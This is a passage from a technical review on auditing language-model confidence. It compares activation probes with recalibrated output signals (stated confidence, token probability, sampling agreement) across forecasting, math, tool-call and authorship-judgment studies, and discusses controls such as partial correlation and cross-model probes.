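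Auditors have several standard ways to recalibrate confidence. Histogram recalibration is a lookup table over bins. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it never reverses the order of two answers. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve:

$$p' = \sigma(a s + b)$$

where *s* is the model's original confidence score, and *a* and *b* come from fitting to graded answers. This is the formula for a linear probe with one input in place of thousands. A fair test of the activations therefore compares a probe with outputs recalibrated on the same grades.

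Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecaster's overconfidence is mainly a failure to report information it has about itself. Their main result doesn't establish this. The probe learned from graded outcomes that a certain pattern of activations goes with 70% accuracy, just as a lookup table built from those outcomes would pair a stated confidence of 0.93 with 70% accuracy. The probe could do this even if the activations contained no calibrated estimate for the model to report.

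### Whose confidence the auditor is measuring

Someone using the forecaster sees the stated probability of 0.93, whatever a probe shows. The probe's ECE of 0.044 measures the calibration of a system made up of the model, the probe and the grades used to fit the probe, so an auditor can't use that figure to certify the stated probabilities.

If Eternis showed users the probe's estimate, the auditor would have to test the model and probe together, and test them again whenever either changed. A developer could also use an internal estimate to change the confidence the model states. Miao and Ungar tried this by steering stated confidence towards an internal estimate of accuracy. Users would then see the adjusted confidence, and the auditor could measure its calibration directly from the model's outputs.

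Confidence that users never see can matter too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the calibration of token probabilities matters for software that decides which answers to accept. A bank's software could likewise use a probe's score to send doubtful answers to an employee. The probe's calibration would then affect which answers the employee checks, even though customers never see the score.

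### Two models without forecasting training

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which they had not trained for forecasting. For each model, they trained probes on 11,835 graded forecasts, used 1,930 others to choose among the probes, and tested on another 2,960. Choosing on separate data avoids the possible bias in the main test.

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
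|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

The probes had much lower ECE here too, but again the researchers did not recalibrate the stated confidence. The probes' higher AUROCs are more informative, because no order-preserving correction to the stated confidence could have produced them.

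Part of this advantage might have come from the probes picking up an answer or probability that the model had already written. The probes used activations from the prompt and the reasoning, up to just before the final answer. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during the reasoning, and in 1,213 of the 2,960 forecasts, GLM-4.5-Air wrote down its probability early.

After removing such cases, the researchers had 423 usable forecasts for GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of stated confidence, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.111, so the difference could be due to chance. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 forecasts remained and the advantage was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149, so the activations ranked that model's forecasts better than stated confidence did. The researchers did not compare these probes with token probability or sampling agreement.

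### Giving the outputs the same grades

Sarfati and colleagues did include recalibrated outputs when they tested mathematical reasoning. They compared Qwen3-8B with a version they had trained using DCPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains reasoning and stated confidence separately. They fitted probes to activations from just before the final answer, using 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset, and tested them on 145 harder problems from the American competitions AIME and AMC, with four answers per problem. The baselines included token probability and, for the DCPO model only, stated confidence, each with and without isotonic recalibration.

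| Model | Probe AUROC | Best output AUROC | Probe ECE | Best output ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| DCPO version | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

For the DCPO version, the probe ranked answers better, but recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE. The paper gives the difference as 0.040, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074, although the ECEs in the table differ by only 0.018. Both figures favour recalibrated stated confidence. It could also have a lower ECE than the probes on new problems from MATH itself.

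The probe's large advantage on the original model is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't ask that model to state its confidence. The probe did better than token probability, but recalibrated stated confidence might have come closer to the probe's performance.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows how much recalibration can change the ranking of methods. Before recalibration, its two probes had ECEs of 0.125 and 0.141, while four output-based signals ranged from 0.130 to 0.629. Platt scaling reduced the output-based ECEs to between 0.016 and 0.037. The probes also improved, but the output-based signals then generally had lower ECEs. A linear probe still had the best Brier score, which suggests that it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

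Internal and output-based estimates should be fitted to the same grades. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by fitting linear probes and recalibrating two output-based signals on the same training questions.

### MICE and tool calls

In *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers had already compared an internal signal with recalibrated outputs for tool calls, which are commands a model writes for other software to run. A wrong call can delete a file or make a purchase, so an assistant should hold back when a call is likely to be wrong. The researchers tested three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on commands for 50 software tools.

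Model-internal confidence estimation (MICE) passes a transformer's intermediate activations through the same final step that turns the last layer into words, which gives a rough draft of the command at every layer. It then measures how similar each draft is to the final command, since a command that changes drastically in the last few layers may be less reliable. A classifier combines these similarities with the command's token probability to estimate the chance that the command is right.

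The researchers trained the classifier on 1,500 commands, used 750 to choose its settings and tested it on another 750. They recalibrated token probability on the same training commands, once with a 25-bin histogram and once with kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of commands with similar probabilities.

The MICE study measured calibration with smooth ECE, which replaces ECE's bins with local averages. Raw token probability had errors between 0.184 and 0.312. Recalibration reduced them to between 0.027 and 0.050, and the main versions of MICE scored between 0.025 and 0.050. The differences between MICE and the recalibrated baselines were not statistically significant, so the internal features gave no clear calibration benefit.

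MICE did help decide which commands to run. The researchers gave one point for running a correct command, zero for running nothing, and a penalty for running a wrong one, then averaged the score over many penalty sizes. MICE with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.144, 0.104 and 0.095 on the three models. The better of the two recalibrated baselines scored 0.118, 0.063 and 0.057.

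The result depended on the classifier. Token probability was the most important single input in both versions of MICE that the researchers examined. In the logistic version, using only that input worked about as well as using all the inputs, and this one-input version is Platt scaling.

### ACUTE and the cost of wrong answers

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to three tasks and six models from four families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, wrote tool calls for the APIGen dataset, and summarised scientific abstracts from SciTLDR. A summary counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary.

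ACUTE uses a random forest that takes token probability and one of three other kinds of input: average activations from one layer, similarities between each layer and the last, or 10 or 20 summary numbers from every layer. The main baselines were raw token probability and the same histogram and kernel corrections as in the MICE study, fitted to graded answers.

To measure how useful a signal is for decisions, the researchers devised another score, EURO. It treats an answer as accepted if its confidence is above a threshold *u*, which is higher when mistakes are more costly:

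$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right accepted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A perfect signal scores 1. On the hundred answers from earlier, with a threshold of two thirds, the model with stated confidences of 80% and 50% accepts the group of 60, which has 48 right answers, and rejects the group of 40, which has 20 wrong ones, for a score of 0.67. A model with a stated confidence of 68% on every answer accepts them all and scores 0.52, although both models have an ECE of zero.

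The table gives averages over the six models, with EURO averaged over all thresholds. "Late activations" means the best-performing layer in the last third of the model.

| Task and score | Raw token probability | Kernel recalibration | ACUTE, late activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, smooth ECE | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, EURO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tool calls, smooth ECE | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
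| Tool calls, EURO | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Summaries, smooth ECE | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Summaries, EURO | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Subramani and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration error between ACUTE and the recalibrated baselines. The baselines tended to give every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy, while ACUTE's estimates varied more and were better for deciding which answers to accept. The gain was clear for multiple choice and tool calls but slight at best for summaries.

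They also tested a larger model, Qwen3-30B, with more recalibration methods. On tool calls, isotonic regression had the lowest calibration error, at 0.021, against 0.063 for late activations. But its EURO score was 0.795, against 0.872 for late activations. Recalibrating ACUTE's own estimates generally reduced their calibration error further, which again shows that a signal's calibration depends partly on how it is fitted.

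MICE and ACUTE use only baselines derived from token probability. They therefore show that internal features can add to that signal, but neither compares those features with the model's stated confidence or with agreement across samples.

### Estimates before the answer and on new questions

A probe can be useful even when it ranks forecasts only as well as the model's stated confidence does. Sarfati and colleagues point out that a probe can give an estimate at any stage of the reasoning, before the model has committed to an answer. A developer could use this to stop a doubtful forecast early or look for more evidence. Probes on the Eternis model already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt.

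But a probe at that point, like the accuracy probe that Miao and Ungar trained, can only distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Some of the difficulty depends on the articles in the prompt. The Eternis model got 86% to 94% of questions right when the articles contained the answer, and about 26% to 33% when they didn't.

Outputs can also provide an early estimate. When a larger Eternis model, with 32 billion parameters, answered without reasoning, its stated confidence for each question closely matched the confidence it gave after reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the standard test. Skipping the reasoning also reduced the compute per answer by a factor of 50 to 70.

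Token probabilities from the same shortcut indicated which questions the model was more likely to get wrong. The model got 56% of questions right in the third where its probability was most concentrated on one answer, and 13% in the third where it was most spread out. This method requires token probabilities and control over how the reply begins, but not activations. A probe, however, can give an estimate during normal reasoning without a separate query.

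Another proposed use of a probe is to check whether the model's written reasoning reflects the evidence it used. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time, the stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary repeated runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. But the researchers found these cases by comparing stated probabilities, so an auditor running the same test would see the change without a probe.

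A probe would be more valuable if it stayed reliable on new kinds of questions where the model's stated confidence became unreliable. The Eternis results give limited evidence that probes stay reliable in such cases.

| Test questions | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence on all three sets, but its lead was smaller on the Sky Sports and Al Jazeera questions than on the standard test. On the Sky Sports questions, the probe was worse calibrated than on the standard test, while stated confidence was slightly better calibrated. On the Al Jazeera questions, ECE rose by 0.096 for the probe and 0.085 for stated confidence.

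On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587, not far above chance. A lookup table can't fix a ranking that poor, so a probe could help most here. However, the researchers don't report the probe's AUROC on these questions, and the probe's lower ECE doesn't show that it ranked the forecasts better.

The mathematics test is better evidence that a probe's calibration can carry over to new questions. On the original Qwen model, the probe stayed fairly well calibrated on harder competition problems, while recalibrated token probability did not. But on the DCPO model, recalibrated stated confidence carried over slightly better than the probe, so an auditor would have to test both on the new questions.

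Subramani and colleagues ran a similar check on MICE by training it on 49 tools, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for every tool. MICE lost its advantage and did about as well as recalibrated token probability. The recalibrated baselines had an easier test, because their training data included all 50 tools.

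## Do internal signals tell an auditor anything the outputs do not?

MICE and ACUTE showed that activations can provide information that token probability does not, but an auditor can also ask the model for its confidence, compare repeated answers and look at the question itself. An internal signal adds value only if it improves error predictions that already use token probability and these other sources.

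### Measuring added value

In the most direct test, the auditor fits two predictors to the same graded answers, one using only outputs and the other using outputs plus the internal signal, and compares their scores on new questions. In the earlier example, a probe split the 60 answers stated at 90% into a more accurate group of 50 and a less accurate group of 10. If stated confidence is the only output used, adding the probe lowers the recalibrated Brier score from 0.196 to 0.166. If the outputs also include sampling agreement, and it already makes the same split, the score is 0.166 without the probe, so the probe adds nothing.

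Some researchers use partial correlation instead, which measures whether a probe's score still rises with errors among answers that have similar output confidence. They predict the probe's score from output confidence and keep only what the prediction misses. They do the same for the errors, then correlate the two sets of leftovers. With one control, the result is

$$r_{se\cdot d} = \frac{r_{se} - r_{sd}\,r_{ed}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{ed}^2)}}$$

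where *s* is the probe's score, *e* is error and *d* is doubt, meaning low output confidence. Suppose the probe's score correlates at 0.5 with error and 0.7 with doubt, and doubt correlates at 0.6 with error. The partial correlation is 0.08 / 0.57, or about 0.14, so most of the original 0.5 came from doubt that the outputs already showed.

A partial correlation removes only what the controls measure. Ten sampled answers give a rough estimate of how often a model's answers agree, so controlling for that estimate does not remove all of the model's uncertainty. A probe that tracks the remaining uncertainty will seem to add information, even though more samples might have provided it.

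### What a probe might be picking up

The most obvious alternative to a probe is the model's own output confidence. In Kumaran's test on Gemma 4, a correctness probe did about as well as stated confidence and token probability combined, so it added almost nothing there. A probe might also predict how often sampled answers would agree, but an auditor could measure that directly by sampling.

Simple features of the text can predict errors too. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance. The study therefore removed the part of each activation that was linearly predictable from prompt length, and used a classifier based only on length as a baseline. This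 removal doesn't rule out a nonlinear effect of length.

A simple length rule can do better than a probe at finding where a model's reasoning goes wrong. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared such a rule with two probes. In one pooled evaluation, the rule scored higher than both probes in all 20 runs.

Question difficulty is harder to control for, because it may not show in the length or the individual words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* controls for it by computing AUROC within each question, comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question. Its probes used activations taken between a model's reasoning and its answer. Within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral 8B, which was 0.07 to 0.24 below the overall AUROCs, depending on the dataset. On this within-question measure, the probes did no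 better than counting how often the model gave each answer. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers worked about as well as a majority vote.

Knowing which questions a model tends to get wrong is still useful, but the auditor may be able to recognise hard questions without access to the model's activations.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe on a model's early activations could predict if its eventual answer would be right. The model was looped, meaning it runs its activations through the same layers several times. To keep the probe from picking up an answer already written, the test used 412 responses in which the model had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens, and 0.515 for surface features.

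The probe's advantage over the word classifier was 0.118, with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.206. The interval is wide partly because only 45 of the answers were wrong. A fine-tuned language model made better use of the visible text than the word classifier did, and the paper concludes that the activations do not outperform every text-based method when answers to different questions are compared. It did find some remaining signal in the activations when comparing two answers to the same question.

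### How much survives controls for output confidence

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measures how much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for output confidence. The probe predicts next-token loss, not whether an answer is correct. This loss is high when the model gives little probability to the token that comes next in a text.

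Carmichael trained linear probes on middle-layer activations from Wikipedia text. The main controls were the highest probability the model gave to any next token and the overall size of the activations. With these controls, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 for the smallest version of GPT-2. It fell to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

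Across 14 models from six families, the main controls reduced the correlation by 60.3% on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. An earlier version of the paper reported a similar average of 57.7% over 13 models. In that version, the correlation for GPT-2 fell from 0.549 to 0.282 with the main controls, and to 0.196 when entropy was added. Adding entropy made a larger difference for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the correlation fell from 0.650 to 0.240 and then to 0.103, about a sixth of its original value. An auditor who controls only for the highest probability could therefore credit a probe with information that the other probabilities already contain.

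The percentages may not apply to answer correctness. Loss and output confidence both come from the same next-token probabilities, so they are bound to be closely related. But a model can give a high probability to a false statement, so controlling for output confidence might remove less of a correctness probe's signal, or there might be less signal to begin with.

Carmichael also used a stricter control, a small neural network trained to predict loss from the model's final-layer activations. On GPT-2, this control cut the remaining correlation at the best layer from 0.288 to 0.140. The middle layer that the probe read therefore held some information that the network did not recover from the last layer. An auditor would need white-box access to apply this control.

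### Models with almost no independent signal

The amount of remaining signal varied greatly between models.

| Model | After confidence controls | After the final-layer control as well |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |

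Pythia models come in different sizes but were trained on the same data with similar methods, which makes their architectures easier to compare. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (parallel units within each attention module) had partial correlations of about 0.10. Six models with other configurations had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. No other Pythia model had 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show whether the number of layers or the number of heads matters.

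Architecture doesn't fully explain why the correlation differs between models, despite the paper's title. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size, but their correlations were 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael attributes the difference to the training recipe.

Pythia 1.4B also had a clear signal early in training. Its partial correlation fell from 0.314 after 1,000 training steps to 0.106 at the end, even though the model became much better at predicting text. More flexible probes didn't recover the signal from the finished model, and no layer had a correlation in the range of the models with stronger signals.

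The text used to train the probe also mattered. A probe trained on C4, a large collection of web text, failed on Qwen 2.5 7B, with a partial correlation of −0.029. In the earlier version of the paper, Carmichael reports that a probe trained on Wikipedia text reached 0.191 when tested on C4. The model therefore had a readable signal on web text, but the probe trained on that text didn't detect it. Carmichael suggests that C4 is more varied and so gave noisier training labels.

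### Errors that only the probe caught

To test whether the remaining signal was useful, Carmichael flagged the 20% of cases that the probe rated most doubtful and, separately, the 20% with the lowest output confidence. The test covered three assistant models and three question sets, on reading comprehension, medical exams and common misconceptions. In seven of the nine combinations, the errors that the probe caught and output confidence missed made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors.

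Some of those catches would happen by chance. If a random monitor flags a share *f* of cases and output confidence already catches a share *c* of the errors, the random monitor should catch this share of errors on its own:

$$\text{caught by chance} = f(1-c)$$

With *f* at 20%, chance alone would give a rate of 10.9% if output confidence caught about 46% of errors, and 13.4% if it caught 33%. Carmichael did not calculate a chance rate for the question sets, so the results don't show that the probe was useful on them. For next-token errors in GPT-2, the probe caught 14.9%, 1.9 points above the 13.0% expected by chance. The two larger Llama models had almost no independent signal but still had rates of 11.6% and 12.0% on next-token errors.

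The probe was poor at detecting fluent false answers to the questions about misconceptions, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 on the three models. Users would probably want the most help with these errors, since nothing in the wording suggests a problem.

### The words of the question

Ghosh and colleagues compared their Qwen2.5 probes with a classifier that used only the words of the question. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model generated an answer, to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual for that model and type of question.

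The researchers tested each probe at 21 depths in the network. They defined its onset as the first depth at which its AUROC reached 0.65 and stayed at least that high at the next depth. At onset, the word classifier did better than the probe in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question type, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. The two tied in one more combination.

At their best layers, the probes beat the word classifier in all 24 combinations, but this was guaranteed because the researchers included a combination only if its probe beat the word classifier at some depth. The average AUROC was 0.88 for the probes and 0.81 for the word classifier on factual recall, and 0.79 and 0.64 on reasoning. The researchers also chose the best layer using no more than 100 questions per combination, which makes the probes' scores higher than they would be on new questions.

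The results on grade-school arithmetic are still hard to explain by vocabulary. For the 7B base model, the word classifier was at chance (0.495), while the probe reached 0.745. The probe might have been detecting some structural feature of the problem, such as the number of steps, which a list of words would miss.

On the 842 questions with every signal, the probe had higher resolution than stated confidence (0.052 against 0.032) but lower resolution than sampling agreement (0.064). Its Brier score was also slightly worse than that of sampling agreement (0.152 against 0.147). The probe would therefore have helped an auditor whose only other signal was stated confidence.

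This comparison doesn't settle whether probes can improve on sampling. The researchers trained the probes to predict disagreement between samples, so at best they could estimate what sampling measures directly. A probe that uses the finished answer and is trained to predict correctness might add more. The comparison also tests each signal separately, but a weaker signal can still help if it catches errors the stronger one misses.

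### Another model's activations

If a probe mostly measures how hard a question is, activations from a different model should work almost as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same questions. Every probe had to predict, without seeing the answer, whether the first model would answer correctly.

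On the full sets of factual questions, two of the three models gained no advantage from their own activations. Gemma gained a small advantage, but its activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that Gemma represents questions in a generally more useful way. On mathematics questions, no model's own activations gave an advantage.

The two models in each pair were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a signal that predicted one model's errors would usually predict the other's too. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They kept the probes trained on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to reverse the outside model's result.

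On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside source, the advantage for the three original models averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers. The advantage appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether each model retrieves a particular fact successfully. There was still no consistent advantage in mathematics.

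The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret. On every question in this group, exactly one of the two models is right, so anything the outside model's activations reveal about its own chance of success is misleading about the target's. Part of the advantage could come from this handicap rather than from extra information in the target's activations.

An auditor also can't pick out these questions without grading both models. Across all questions, the outside models did about as well. An auditor without white-box access to a commercial model could therefore give the same questions to an open model and train a probe on the open model's activations to predict the grades of the commercial model's answers. A probe on the commercial model would have to do better than this to justify the extra access.

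### Moving a probe to new questions

Internal signals that add information on one set of questions may add none on another, and the evidence on transfer is mixed so far. The best result for factual questions comes from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, whose probe for Qwen3-14B was trained only on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. On EntityQuestions, which asks about facts such as people's birthplaces, the probe had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. On questions that people had typed into Google, the probe's AUROC was 0.826, compared with 0.705 for stated confidence.

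The probe's ECE was also much lower on both sets (0.014 and 0.078, compared with 0.529 and 0.436 for stated confidence), but stated confidence had not been corrected using graded answers. On the mathematics dataset MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a probe to help decide when a model should give up on a question during its reasoning. A probe trained on grade-school math problems from GSM8K worked nearly as well on the competition problems of OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K was slightly worse, but in both directions the transferred probe did better than every baseline.

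The clearest failures come from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which moved correctness probes between three datasets without refitting them. It measured how much more accurate each probe was than always guessing the more common outcome. For a Llama model, the average margin was 18.9 points on the original dataset and 15.2 points on the others, so the probes kept 81% of their advantage. The figure was −54% for a Gemma model and −14% for a Qwen model, meaning that their transferred probes did worse, on average, than always guessing the more common outcome. Gemma's probes had done better than Qwen's before the move, so a good score on the original dataset was a poor guide to transfer.

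A probe can score above chance on a new task and still discriminate only weakly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish reasoning states that recover from those that fail, then tested them across 25 tasks. The probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, but their average AUROC was only 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B when the tasks were of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 when they were of different types.

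Kumaran and colleagues found that the error-detection signal in Gemma 3 27B transferred well in only one direction. When they looked only at wrong answers, transfer was moderate in both directions, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.627. An audit of a bank's assistant therefore needs graded answers to the bank's own questions, even if a probe has worked elsewhere. The auditor should also test the probe separately on each other language customers use and on each new version of the model.

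### Controls for a claim of added value

A fair comparison starts with the strongest predictor the auditor can build from outputs, fitted to the same grades as the probe. Its inputs should include stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and, if the interface returns them, token probabilities and their entropy. They should also include the length and wording of the question and answer, and an estimate from an outside model that has read both.

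All answers to the same question should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can learn which questions are hard from answers it has already seen. The auditor should choose the layer and position on separate data, then resample whole questions to get a confidence interval for the improvement. AUROC within questions shows whether the signal distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to the same question. If the probe uses activations from a model's reasoning, the auditor should repeat the test on responses that haven't yet revealed the answer.

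An auditor who combines internal signals with outputs should check that the combined predictor does at least as well as one using the outputs alone. Compressing activations and text features together before fitting the combined probe, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did in earlier versions of its analysis, can lose a few useful text features among thousands of activations.

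The answer also depends on which outputs are available. A probe might improve on stated confidence but add nothing to token probabilities. If a vendor doesn't return those probabilities, asking for them would be simpler than asking for the weights and activations.

A probe may add nothing because the outputs already contain the useful information, or because the probe had too little training data. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Carmichael found partial correlations of about 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens for each number in the model's vectors, but 0.215 with 600. The low results were consistent across runs, so repeating the test wouldn't have revealed the problem. An auditor can check for this by using more data and by running the same procedure on an open model in which others have found a signal.

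Third, the model may have no signal that a probe can read, as seems to be the case for the larger Llama models and Pythia 1.4B. If a probe flags no errors in such a model, that isn't evidence that its answers are right. The auditor has to rely on the graded outputs, which may not reveal every error. Carmichael tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, so an auditor of a larger commercial model can't tell in advance whether it will have a readable signal.

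## Can internal comparisons separate a change in knowledge from a change in style?

When a model has a readable internal signal, an auditor can measure it before and after training and compare it with the outputs. If a vendor retrains the bank's assistant and the AUROC of its stated confidence rises, probes on both versions might show whether the model gained information about its errors or only began to report information it already had.

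### The same questions, before and after

The auditor compares the outputs of both versions on the same questions and prompt, and also fits a correctness probe to each version.

The new version will answer some questions differently, which changes the grades the probe has to predict. To keep the grades fixed, the auditor can run a second test in which both versions read the same questions and answers, such as the old version's answers. Only the model then changes, although the new version is reading some answers it would not have written.

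| Outputs | Probe fitted to each version | What this suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Same score | Training changed how the model reports what it represents | The probe was already at its maximum, or it detects only how hard a question is |
| Change | Different score | Training changed what the model represents | The information moved to a layer or position that the probe doesn't cover |
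| No change | Different score | The model gained or lost information that doesn't reach its answers | The probe had too few graded answers to give a steady score |

If only ECE changes, the auditor can check for relabelling with outputs alone, so the probe matters most when AUROC changes too.

### Old probes and new probes

The auditor can also apply the old version's probe to the new version without refitting it, to test whether the information is still in the same place and form. Fitting a new probe instead tests whether a probe can still find the information anywhere in the new version's activations. Suppose the activations contain just two numbers, and in the old version the first is high for right answers and the second is noise. If training swaps their roles, the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.5 because it now reads noise, while a new probe finds the signal in the second number and does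 as well as the old probe did on the old version.

The old probe's score can also stay the same while a new probe's score improves, because training the model may add information in a direction the old probe doesn't use.

A new probe can score the same as the old one even when the model's knowledge has changed. If training makes a model forget ten facts and learn ten others, accuracy stays the same and the probes might have an AUROC of 0.80 both before and after. The auditor would have to compare the versions question by question to notice the change. A probe that mostly detects hard questions from their wording can also keep its score, since training doesn't change the wording.

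*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) provided early evidence on whether probes trained on one version of a model work on another. It found a "truthfulness" direction by subtracting a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. This direction was very similar in base models and their post-trained versions. The paper also tested base-model probes on post-trained models and concluded from the results that post-training preserves the direction. But these probes judged statements that the researchers supplied, so the result may not extend to a model's information about its own errors.

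### Judging who wrote a text

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) comes closest to testing the full comparison. It covers six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Training can't change who wrote a text, so the correct answers were the same for both versions of a model.

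Laubrock measured how strongly each model leaned towards "AI" or "human" from the probabilities it gave to the two words, then converted the AUROC of this preference to $d'$, the measure of sensitivity that Kumaran and colleagues used for error detection:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$$

A $d'$ of 0 means chance performance, and a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. A negative value means the model leaned towards "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A general bias towards one answer doesn't affect $d'$, because it shifts the preference equally for every text. A negative $d'$ therefore can't come from a badly placed threshold, which explained most of the failure in the small model that Villuri and colleagues studied.

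Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance, and post-training made them worse on average. With the same plain prompt before and after post-training, $d'$ fell by 0.34 (95% interval, 0.11 to 0.56), which near chance is a drop of about 0.1 in AUROC. The change varied widely. Gemma 3 12B's $d'$ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on textbook summaries, while OLMo 2 7B's rose from −0.07 to 0.28 on chats.

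This appears to be a change in how models report what they represent, although two findings make that less certain. Classifiers using only word frequencies matched or beat the probes, so the probes may have been detecting ordinary features of the wording that any version of a model would encode. In four of the six model families, new probes at the end of the prompt also did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. For Gemma 3 4B on textbook summaries, the probe's $d'$ fell by 0.90, so some information had become harder to read there.

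The decline also depended on how the prompt was worded. The change averaged −0.29 across three wordings, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined with all three, and five of those declined reliably each time. With the original prompt, six declines remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Laubrock chose which comparisons to include in that correction after seeing the results, and five declines remained significant under a stricter correction.

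Post-training also made the models' probabilities more extreme. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge who used these figures as prior odds would shift its log-odds for every text by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$$

The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 on average. After post-training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Their log-odds also varied more from text to text. An auditor who measured confidence from token probabilities could therefore see a large change in calibration even when the ranking of texts had barely changed.

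### Where the change happened

Laubrock tested whether post-training had reorganised the activations by applying probes trained on one version of each model to the other version. The average loss in $d'$ was at most 0.15 at any depth when the probes were applied at the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss was 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the network. New probes could still recover much of the information there, so an auditor who used only the old probe would have greatly overestimated how much had disappeared.

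Laubrock then used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. The layers fit together because both versions started from the same pretrained weights. The table gives results for Apertus 1.5 8B, a 32-layer model, on the textbook summaries. "Fine-tuned" means the version after the first stage of post-training, which trains the model on example replies.

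| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | $d'$ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

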